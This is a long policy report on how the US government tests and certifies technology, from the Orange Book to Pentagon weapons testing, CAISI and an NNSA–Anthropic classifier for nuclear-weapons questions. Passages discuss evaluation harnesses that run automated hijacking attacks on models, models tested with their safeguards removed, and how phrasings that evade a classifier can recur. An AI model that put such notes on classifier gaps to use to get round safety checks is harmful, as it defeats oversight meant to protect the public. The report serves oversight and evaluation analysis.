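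Agencies were also lax about specifying security requirements. The academies' committee looked at 30 federal requests for proposals from 1989, 10 from the Pentagon and 20 from civilian agencies. Five contained no security requirements. Thirteen cited government security standards, including five of the Pentagon's. The sample was small and not random, so its percentages don't mean much, but it is striking that only two of the ten Pentagon requests named a class from the Orange Book, the Pentagon's own criteria.

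Officials could also drop a requirement after setting it. Competitors objected that strict security rules limited competition, and an Air Force purchasing office removed a C2 requirement for personal computers because no conforming machine was available. Budget pressure led other offices to make security an optional extra. Someone in the industry told MacKenzie and Pottinger that requests would imply strong security requirements, "and then they would be waived, watered down".

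Each of these decisions was defensible. An office that needs computers this year cannot buy a product that doesn't exist, and it can hardly refuse a faster, cheaper one because the evaluation centre has a backlog. The Air Force planned to use a secure database from Sybase for a year before the centre could assess it, because the centre had not finished its criteria for databases. But vendors noticed that agencies bought unrated products anyway, and as vendors built fewer rated products, agencies needed more exceptions.

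Some agencies would have avoided the higher classes even if products had been plentiful. A Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military e-mail found that the mandatory rules made a system almost unusable. An officer working on Secret material could not simply answer an unclassified message, because that would mean writing to a lower classification level. Designers had to let some programs break the rules, which weakened the argument that the whole system was secure. The criteria also became outdated quickly. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* notes that their classes explicitly addressed standalone computers, and by the 1990s most of the difficult problems were in networks.

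Commercial customers did not make up the difference. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to data than about keeping it confidential, and few companies classify their staff and files as a military does. Commercial customers wanted roughly what C2 already offered.

### Digital's secure VAX

In 1981 Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, began planning an A1 system for the VAX, its main line of machines. A feasibility study in 1982 was favourable. The design was a virtual machine monitor, a layer of software that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Each could run an ordinary operating system at its own security level, and only the monitor needed an A1 rating.

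A research prototype was running by 1984. MacKenzie and Pottinger, drawing on the team's own 1991 retrospective, describe the engineering as largely successful. The kernel came to almost 50,000 executable statements, which was large for software meant to be small enough to analyse completely. The team never finished the formal specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines, and one member admitted that the proof work and the programming never fitted together ideally. Still, the team was confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, and outside customers began full field tests in late 1989, which went very well.

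Digital cancelled the product in 1990, before selling any. Lipner was the manager responsible, and he gave several reasons:

- The VAX model that the kernel ran on was near the end of its life, and was slow and expensive beside Digital's newest machines.
- The team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, to save time. Potential customers complained.
- Customers were moving from shared machines to individual workstations, which had much less need for a system that kept users of one machine apart.
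- Export controls would probably have interfered with many sales, even to close NATO allies.

Digital planned to fix the first three problems, but Lipner could not convince himself that sales would ever repay the cost. By 1990 the company had already spent most of the development money and could not get it back. Since it cancelled the product anyway, it must have expected future sales to fall short even of the cost of finishing and supporting it. In the investment rule, N was too small even when F included only those remaining costs.

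Lipner was explaining his own decision, and some of his colleagues thought there were enough customers. But other companies had a similar experience. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to get an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would add at most 5% to the market for B3, so the company stopped doing formal proofs. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for its personal computer, then gave it to a security firm that Walker had founded.

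The effect of export controls is harder to judge. The government reviewed each proposed sale abroad of a B3 or A1 system separately, and over three years it approved every application, about 15 a year, so refusals cannot explain the small market. The academies' committee thought that delay and uncertainty deterred vendors, many of which earned half their revenue abroad. A vendor that built B3 security into its main product would have moved that whole product from ordinary commercial licensing to the rules for munitions. Companies that decided not to try would not appear among the approved applications. The controls therefore made highly secure systems riskier to sell while another part of the government was asking vendors for them.

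A rival design, LOCK, did reach its users. It began as a research project that aimed to meet or exceed A1, and over seven years it became a product called the Standard Mail Guard (Smith 2001, *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*). The government paid for its development under contract, so the company did not need to recover those costs from sales.

### Laboratories that vendors pay

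The American centre evaluated only American products, so other governments set up their own schemes, and a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. European officials also disliked that each Orange Book class tied features to assurance. A simple device with very reliable software could not get a high rating, because the high classes required elaborate features. The Common Criteria, an international standard first published in January 1996, separated features from assurance. In 1999 it replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart.

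The way evaluations were paid for also changed. The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had planned to license commercial laboratories to test products up to B1, and vendors would choose a laboratory and pay its fee. This became the normal arrangement under the Common Criteria, and government bodies oversee the laboratories and certify the results.

Laboratories that earn a fee for each product add capacity because they can hire more staff as demand rises, whereas a government centre with a fixed budget can only let its queue grow. The agreement between governments also made each evaluation more useful to vendors. By 2015, 17 countries ran evaluations and another nine accepted the results, so a vendor could use one certificate in 26 countries.

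However, the laboratory now works for the company whose product it judges. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, warned in 2001 that vendors would shop around for the laboratory that would evaluate them most leniently. Suppose, for illustration, that a lenient report keeps a client who will bring in $200,000 of future profit, and that the supervising agency has a 5% chance of noticing and withdrawing the laboratory's licence. The laboratory then gains from being strict only if its licence is worth more than $4 million. If the agency rechecks enough reports to catch half of the lenient ones, the licence needs to be worth only more than $400,000.

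Some of the best evidence on how auditors should be paid and assigned comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Factory-paid auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Centrally paid auditors reported far more honestly, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Smokestack readings are also easier to recheck than a judgement about software. But central payment and random assignment would be cheap to copy,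 including for auditors who work under the 2026 White House accord on AI.

Paying evaluators from public funds does not fix the other weakness of these schemes, which is that evaluators tend to examine documents more closely than products. The NSA's evaluators were already demanding extra paperwork in the mid-1980s, when vendors paid them nothing, and early Common Criteria evaluators did the same. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and it became clear that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others.

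A rating could also cover a configuration that hardly anyone used. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive. The same problem would arise if an AI model passed its tests without internet access and was then given that access in service.

Members of the Common Criteria eventually decided that the detailed examinations, and the design documents they required, brought no benefit. They moved to narrow lists of security features with specified tests for each. In 2014 the American scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Specified tests are quicker and leave a lenient laboratory less room for interpretation. But they check only whether the listed features work, so an attacker may still get in by going around them.

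Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He credits it with making vendors take security seriously and with starting the international schemes, but thinks it led researchers to spend years on controls that few customers used. Many vendors added logins, audit records and file permissions, which are now common, though nobody knows whether they would have done so anyway. Lipner writes largely from a vendor's perspective and lacked access to the government's internal records. Still, the most ambitious part of the plan failed, since only one of the highly rated systems, a descendant of SCOMP, was still on sale in 2014.

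### Getting buyers to follow an AI rule

A rule that the Pentagon may buy only evaluated AI models would run into the same difficulties sooner, because models change faster than operating systems did. If an evaluation takes a year and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days, programme managers will ask for waivers, with a good argument each time. Evaluators would have to finish a first round of tests within weeks, then update the results for each new version.

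Starting with requirements that some products already meet would also help, because offices following the rule would then have something to buy. The Pentagon could raise the standard on published dates and pay directly for the most demanding work, as the government did with LOCK.

Some waivers are necessary, because a commander may urgently need a tool that nobody has evaluated. Each waiver could include an official's name, a reason and an end date, and Congress could receive a yearly count. Before spending money on safety, vendors could then see how many of their customers were obeying the rule.

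## The military's own test offices and budgets

The Pentagon tests weapons under different rules from those it wrote for computers. The armed services employ their own testers, and an office outside the services has checked their work since 1983, so vendors cannot choose a lenient laboratory. But much of the money for testing comes from the budget of the weapon being tested, and the outside office lost about half its staff in 2025.

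### Who pays for which test

In developmental tests, which come first, engineers from the contractor and the programme office check whether a weapon meets its technical specifications. The programme pays for these tests out of its own research and development money. For the drone that hunts armoured vehicles, the engineers might measure how far its camera can see and how long its battery lasts.

In an operational test, ordinary troops use the weapon in combat-like conditions, often against people playing the enemy. Each service has a test agency that runs these trials and reports to the service's leaders, not to the programme manager. The programme usually pays for the flying hours, targets and ammunition. The large government test ranges may charge Pentagon customers only the direct costs of a trial, and separate appropriations cover the ranges' upkeep.

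The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) runs few trials itself, but for major weapons it must approve the plan for an operational test, including the planned funding, before the test can start. It then writes its own assessment, which may differ from the service's. The office has a separate appropriation, so a programme manager cannot cut its funding to balance a programme's budget.

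By law, the director of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office must report on a weapon's tests before full production, but the defence secretary can go ahead after an unfavourable report. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* slightly overstates this requirement by saying the office must sign off first.

### When a late programme pays for its own test

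Suppose a drone programme has set aside $12 million for 30 trial attacks, and the drone has a hidden fault that spoils one attack in ten. The chance that 30 trials would miss the fault is about 4% (0.9³⁰). The programme is late and over budget, so its manager cuts the trials to 12, which frees $7.2 million but raises the chance of missing the fault to about 28% (0.9¹²).

Operational tests come near the end of development, when money is short and the delivery date is close, so each cut to testing can look reasonable even to an honest manager. Repairing a fault found in testing delays the programme further, while missing it lets the programme meet its date and leaves soldiers to discover the fault later, probably under another manager.

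Congress created the operational test office because it no longer trusted the services to judge their own weapons. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, traces the decision to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests embarrassingly. The Senate voted for the office by 91 to 5. In 1986, after the Army ran unrealistic tests of the Bradley armoured vehicle, Congress added live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to see whether it and its crew would survive.

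### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered immediate cuts to the office. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid fielding of weapons. He limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, ended its contractor support within seven days and estimated the saving at more than $300 million a year.

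News reports and official documents give different figures for the office's earlier size because they count different things. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted the people actually working there. Other figures come from a 2026 GAO review, *Weapon Systems Testing*, and from a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cite GAO's briefing slides (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

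| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | People in post before the memo (82 civilians, 12 military) | Military Times |
| 118 | Civilian staff before the memo, probably authorised posts, since only 82 civilians were at work | CBS News |
| 126 | Authorised civilian posts before the memo | Senator Warren's office |
| 89 | Total of GAO's list of authorised civilian posts by area, May 2025 | GAO |
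| 30 | Civilian posts after the memo | GAO |
| 45 | Authorised civilian posts in January 2026 | GAO |

GAO labels both 89 and 126 as authorised posts, and the gap between them is hard to explain. The office shrank by about half in people, from 94 to 45 including the 15 military posts, and by about three quarters in authorised civilian posts. By January 2026 the Pentagon had restored 15 of the civilian posts, too late for the early news reports to include.

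The office cost roughly $377 million a year, according to CBS News. Little of the $300 million in savings can have come from salaries, because cutting 96 civilian posts would save only $24 million even at $250,000 a post. The rest has to come from contractors, studies and other test activities. The organisation most affected was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit whose staff analysed tests for the office and kept its data. Its president told employees that the Pentagon had terminated all of its tasks for the office.

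The Pentagon has not published the review behind the memo. Albon (2025) reported another motive in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*. Unnamed sources told her that the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence project, had helped to trigger the cuts.

### What GAO found a year later

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Action officers, the staff who follow individual weapons, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They said this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The end of the contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of the secure rooms its staff needed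 for classified work.

The list had shrunk from 265 programmes to 173, for several reasons. POGO counted only the programmes whose operational tests the office oversees, and found a fall from 251 to 152. The programmes the office dropped include a new Army rifle, the first wholly new standard-issue one since the M16 family.

GAO's figures give a rough idea of the workload. In May 2025 the four groups covering air, naval, space and land weapons had 62 authorised civilian posts for about 265 programmes, or roughly four programmes per post. In June they had 17 posts, or about ten programmes per post even using the shorter list of programmes, and by January 2026 they had 28, or about six per post.

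GAO also examined the middle tier of acquisition, a faster way of buying weapons that lets a programme skip many of the usual steps to build a prototype or field a weapon within about five years. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch such programmes more closely, but by February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on its list, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

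### How much the smaller office matters for safety

The Pentagon argues that weapons arrive too slowly and that the testing-oversight office repeated work the services already do. Delays can also endanger soldiers, such as those who wait three extra years for a counter-drone gun. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, a former senior defence official said that a smaller office was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services run the tests and have a robust organisation for doing so. The official would have worried more about a change in testing standards, which the memo did not order.

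Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, thought that 30 people could not do everything the law requires. The annual report for 2024 alone ran to 498 pages. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, also questioned the decision and said it would in effect reverse congressional policy.

The former official is probably right about ordinary equipment such as a truck, whose faults service testers have every reason to report. The argument is weaker for a weapon that a service badly wants. After the nuclear accidents of the 1960s, the service that would use a weapon still chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and known fixes were delayed for years. The operational test office exists to prevent that arrangement, but its smaller staff must now choose which weapons to examine. GAO's evidence comes largely from the office's employees, who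 have reason to defend the office. That evidence describes a risk, not an accident, and eighteen months is too short to count failures.

In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Yet the administration proposed cutting the office's 2027 budget by two thirds, according to Lebanon24, a Lebanese news site relaying a report in the American magazine Responsible Statecraft.

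By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had also removed the office's annual reports, some of them decades old, from its public website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from them. AI does make this easier, but removing the old reports protects little because other people had years to copy them. The law also requires an unclassified version of each new report. Public reports let a buyer in another service or an allied country learn which weapon failed without paying for another test.

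### Why AI strains this system

Developers may update a drone's software every week, and the service cannot repeat a months-long trial for every version. An update that helps the drone recognise tanks in snow can make it worse at recognising them in dust.

Failures also depend on the surroundings. Suppose testers want to try the drone in five kinds of weather, over four kinds of terrain, against four kinds of target, at three levels of jamming, and by day and night. That makes 480 combinations. Testing each one 30 times would take 14,400 flights, or almost two years at 20 flights a day.

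Testers can fly far fewer tests by covering every pair of conditions, such as snow with heavy jamming, instead of every full combination. A well-chosen set of 20 combinations covers every pair, and its 600 flights would take a month. This shorter plan can miss a fault that appears only when snow, jamming and darkness occur together. Simulators can search for such cases cheaply, but someone then has to check the simulator against real flights.

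Test ranges and data are scarce as well. Strong jamming can disrupt civilian aircraft and communications, so testers in the United States can do it only in certain places and with clearance. Pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles under camouflage are few and often secret. Once a vendor has seen the test pictures, it can train its model on them, so testers need new ones for the next round. A single drone programme has little reason to pay for a stock of pictures that every later programme will use, so Arrow's public-good problem exists inside the Pentagon too.

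### The rule on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, sets special rules for weapons with autonomous functions. It does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the main testing rules are strict:

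- Developers must check the hardware and software rigorously and test the weapon realistically, both in development and in operational trials.
- The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- It must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- After a change, testers must check that critical safety features still work, with automated tools where feasible.

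Most weapons that pick their own targets also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. The directive exempts some, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against a sudden barrage. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

The directive provides no money for any of this, so a programme that is behind schedule has the same reason to skimp on a retest as on the original trial. The directive relies on the operational test office to judge whether the weapons on that office's list have met the standard. The office does not make that judgment for a drone that arrives by a faster route and never joins the list.

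The gap is larger for software that only advises people. A system that ranks possible targets for an officer is not a weapon, so the directive's tests do not apply to it. Its errors can still kill people if the officer approves its suggestions out of habit. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that to exercise judgment over a military AI system, people must thoroughly understand its operating limits, through testing and training among other things.

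### What the chief AI office has bought

The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which later became part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, tried to make AI testing easy to order. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported a planned set of purchase agreements, with a ceiling of more than $249 million, under which vetted companies would offer testing to any part of the department. In its announcement of the resulting contract, JAIC promised common criteria, metrics and standards.

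A one-page guide from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) lists what offices can buy under the agreements, including test data, testing software, tests of algorithms and complete systems, and trials with human users. The ceiling is the most that offices may spend, and each office normally pays for its own order. The agreements save a programme manager months of contracting, but the manager can still skip the test.

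The chief AI office also has a division that assesses AI systems. ExecutiveGov reported that the division asked experts about gaps in the testing of generative AI.

In October 2026 GAO reported that the office's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan, 29 were incomplete in April. A council meant to share good practice across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing, although officials had said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. The posts would cost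 very little compared with the military AI budget, so the shortage here looks more like a choice about priorities than a lack of money.

### A shared evaluation system

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common way to test AI systems. They called the project MYSTIC DEPOT, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026). A harness is software that gives a model tasks, records what it does and scores the results. This one would let evaluators run any company's model on the same tasks, on ordinary, secret or fully disconnected networks.

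The requested harness would assess new models as companies release them, simulate network failures repeatably, and run automated attacks that try to hijack or confuse a model. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, notes that evaluators must compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. That comparison matters because a model can outperform an analyst on its own and still make the pair perform worse if the analyst stops checking its output.

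Companies would also write and maintain government-specific benchmarks, protected against vendors who train for the test. The scheme must not systematically favour any vendor or design, which could be hard to ensure if an AI developer helps to build it. If the Pentagon paid for the harness centrally, a manager would save little by skipping a test. Officials intend to use the harness across many programmes, which would spread its fixed cost.

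A harness tests software on a computer, so it is better suited to a model that summarises intelligence reports than to a drone flying through fog. It may also face competition within the government. A month earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had separately sought information about AI testing in its *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026).

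### Test hubs in the fiscal 2027 defence bill

Subcommittee text from May 2026 in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would help testers find sites for physical trials. It would give the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges, 180 days to list every test site in the country that the military could use, including those of universities and companies. The center could also let contractors and researchers use the list.

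Besides the compulsory list, the center's director could open regional test hubs at home or abroad, at sites chosen partly for realistic threats and weather. A small drone company might gain most from the hubs, since it cannot build its own range and may wait a long time for a slot at a government one.

Other sections deal with what happens after a test. One would require people across the Pentagon to report AI incidents promptly, including near misses, and would protect those who report in good faith. For the most serious cases, officials would have to confirm the fix was in place before anyone continued using the system. Another section would close the gap for target-ranking software by having the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09 and its other policies to cover AI that materially influences decisions about force. The updated policies would include rules for quickly revalidating a changed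 system.

The bill would also let the Pentagon use any of its main types of funding for software at any stage of its life. A programme could then pay to retest a model after moving from research to procurement funding, which the current separation between them makes awkward. Another section would speed up the approval of new AI models, leaving evaluators less time for each.

The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's version differs. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) judged the House friendlier to industry and the Senate more willing to impose reporting requirements. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate a common text (The Legal 500, 2026, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*).

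Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defence spending law to "get resolved at the same time", Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported. In early December twelve senators were still asking for provisions on military cooperation with Israel to be removed, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The test provisions were therefore not yet law on 5 December, and negotiators could still drop them. If the hubs stay in the bill, the center will need an appropriation before it can open one.

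## Government AI institutes and their agreements with companies

The Pentagon's testers examine systems that the Pentagon plans to use, so they don't test whether a commercial model could help someone make a nerve agent. No customer pays for that test either. CAISI, a small office in the US Commerce Department, has tested for such abilities since 2024. Companies give it free access to their models, often before release, and the government provides people who know what a working weapon requires, at no charge to the companies.

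Each side barters for something it can't easily buy. A company can hire chemists, but not a nuclear weapon designer who is free to use everything he knows. The government can buy a subscription to a released model, but not a version with its safeguards removed. One drawback of barter is that CAISI's budget stays the same however many models arrive, whereas a private testing firm that gets more orders earns the money to hire more testers.

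### What happens in a test

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and reached its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, which made five developers in all. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the companies had not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is CAISI's parent body.)

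Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or missing safeguards. Suppose evaluators set a model 20 tasks that someone planning a chemical attack would have to solve. The version on sale refuses all 20, and the version without safeguards completes 12. By testing only the version on sale, officials would learn that the refusals work on those 20 tasks, but they need to test the other version to learn how much the model could help someone who stole a copy or got around the refusals.

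Low scores need checking too, because a model's performance depends on the software and tools around it, and the testers may have set it up badly. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it reached an answer by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty. Agents carry out many steps unaided, so testers may not be able to tell what went wrong from the end result alone. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent testing, gave the example of booking a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking is right will miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way.

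Most of the government's weapons specialists work outside the Commerce Department. CAISI reaches them through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who can join evaluations and comment on them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where test questions can contain secret information.

CAISI then shares what it found, and any change the company makes is voluntary.

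Forty evaluations is a lot for an office with CAISI's budget. CAISI received $10 million for each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, plus a $10 million loan. Even if all $40 million had gone to the evaluations, they would have averaged about $1 million each, and some of the money paid for writing standards and guidance.

### A classifier for nuclear questions

A different agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has produced the clearest example of what such an exchange can achieve. The NNSA, which looks after American nuclear weapons within the Energy Department, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear bomb. The agency and the company then built a classifier, a program that sorts users' conversations with a model into worrying and harmless ones.

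NNSA could not share much of what it knows about which questions matter because that information is classified, and Anthropic could not hand over user information because it had promised its users privacy. So NNSA's specialists wrote a list of warning signs that they could lawfully share with the company's engineers. The list had to distinguish weapon design from nuclear power, medicine and arms control, which use much of the same vocabulary. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on several hundred invented conversations. NNSA checked the results against its own judgement, and the two sides adjusted the classifier and tested it again.

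In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. It caught 94.8% of the questions about weapons and raised no false alarms.

The 5.2% that got through is a bigger problem than it looks, because a phrasing that gets past the classifier once will probably get past it again. If misses were random, two questions in a row would both get through only about 0.3% of the time, and a persistent user would soon be caught.

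The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If 100 of the invented conversations were harmless and none set off an alarm, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3%, by the same rule that applied to nuclear accident tests. That would mean up to 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. When Anthropic began using the classifier on real traffic, news from the Middle East had set people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some innocent conversations, which a second stage of review then cleared.

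No customer would have paid for this classifier, and neither Anthropic nor the government could have built it alone. Anthropic was able to offer the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, because the warning signs were already suitable for sharing outside the government. The classifier only protects models that people reach through a company's own service, because anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can leave it out.

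### CAISI's money

Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI work at NIST in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks spending bills. The $10 million is a ceiling, so NIST could lawfully spend less on CAISI.

CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mainly helps agencies replace old computer systems. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that from February 2024 the fund required new borrowers to repay at least half. Repayment makes sense for an agency whose new system is cheaper to run, but testing whether a model understands nerve agents doesn't save agencies money. Half of CAISI's loan would be $5 million, or six months of its appropriation.

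The administration asked for a large increase for fiscal 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the request at $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Two NIST officials put it at $28 million in a June presentation (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*).

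The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered up to $15 million, from which NIST would have to fund a grant programme on the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location. Chip verification would therefore compete with model testing for the same money. The committee also wanted a framework for securing AI systems and guidance on open-source models, both within 180 days. Its bill would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, leaving managers less money to transfer from them.

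Another House committee has backed more money for CAISI, though it cannot provide the money itself. In June 2026 the science committee unanimously approved a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte thought the need was closer to $100 million and proposed that figure, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what CAISI required. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at a hearing in July that CAISI could use more. He said that people able to do this testing can easily earn more in the private sector, so the government has to attract them for short "tours of duty".

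| Amount per year | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10m | Most that CAISI could receive from Congress in fiscal 2026 |
| $15m | Most it could receive under the House spending bill for fiscal 2027 |
| $20m | Authorisation in the Obernolte bill |
| $26m | Institute for Progress estimate for a "limited" CAISI |
| $27m–$28m | President's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84m | Institute for Progress estimate for an "equipped" CAISI |
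| About $100m | Obernolte's own view of the need |

No spending bill covering CAISI had become law by 5 December. Under a stopgap, CAISI would keep receiving money at about the 2026 rate, without the loan.

### Where the $84 million comes from

The two estimates in the table come from the Institute for Progress, one of some two dozen groups that joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) in a letter urging House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. But its researchers published their method, so anyone can check the calculation.

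They started with the tasks that the White House and the Commerce Department had given CAISI, and estimated how many people each would take, after talking to members of evaluation organisations and looking at staffing in bodies such as the British institute. Each person costs about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 and a multiplier of 1.8 for benefits and running costs. For the larger version of CAISI, the tasks come to:

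- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
- $13.7 million to run the tests and monitor AI progress
- $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries
- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government

About 150 technical staff would cost $52 million. The researchers added one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, plus 10% for overheads, 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. With one support worker for every six technical staff, the total is about $79 million, close to their estimate of "up to $84 million". The smaller version would run basic evaluations and set minimum standards, but have little capacity to work with industry or other governments.

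The $79 million figure depends most on salaries. If CAISI had to pay $250,000 to attract the same people, it would rise to about $100 million, which is Obernolte's figure.

The weakest assumption is that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", which lets the researchers treat much of the engineering as an early cost that later falls away. Commercial benchmarks have not lasted nearly that long, and a test of dangerous knowledge also loses its value if the questions leak into training data. Tests about making a known nerve agent will last longer than some others because the steps do not change. Tests of hacking ability will need constant replacement, and the advocates have probably asked for too little money to cover that.

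The Institute for Progress points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter. It is also 0.14% of what the Pentagon requested for AI and joint command systems.

The researchers mention that CAISI could raise money without a new appropriation by selling evaluations to other agencies, which federal law allows. They regard this as a stopgap, but it would also give CAISI paying customers, an advantage they don't discuss. If the Pentagon wanted to know within 30 days whether a new model was fit for some classified use, it could order the work and pay for the testers. But CAISI might then spend its time on whatever the richest agency wanted. A NIST Foundation, which Congress has considered, could take private gifts for the same purposes.

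### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. The Associated Press reported in November that its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's, which would be about $80 million. The institute itself has reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. British salaries are also lower, so the same money can pay for more staff.

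The Institute for Progress calculates that if the United States devoted the same share of government spending to its own centre as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year. That looks too high. The US federal government spends roughly four times as much as the British government, which would put the equivalent above $300 million, though the researchers may have counted one of the budgets differently. A share of government spending is also an odd target, since testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

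Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers gave more emphasis to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It works with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Like CAISI, it can test companies' models before release only if they agree, and it has no power to stop a launch.

Unlike CAISI, the British institute also funds a good deal of outside research. Its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, opened in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with about 60 projects selected in eight countries. That is a little less than AI Forge's $40 million, and none of it is reserved for military problems. Contributors include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI.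 Their support lets the institute fund more projects, but it also means that some of the firms it tests help finance its grants.

### Testing by permission

Any of the five companies can stop lending its models to CAISI, so evaluators know that a harsh report might end the access they need for the next one. If one company withdrew, CAISI would lose access to a fifth of the models, perhaps the most important ones. Nothing public shows that CAISI has softened a finding for this reason, but evaluators could feel this pressure without any company making a threat.

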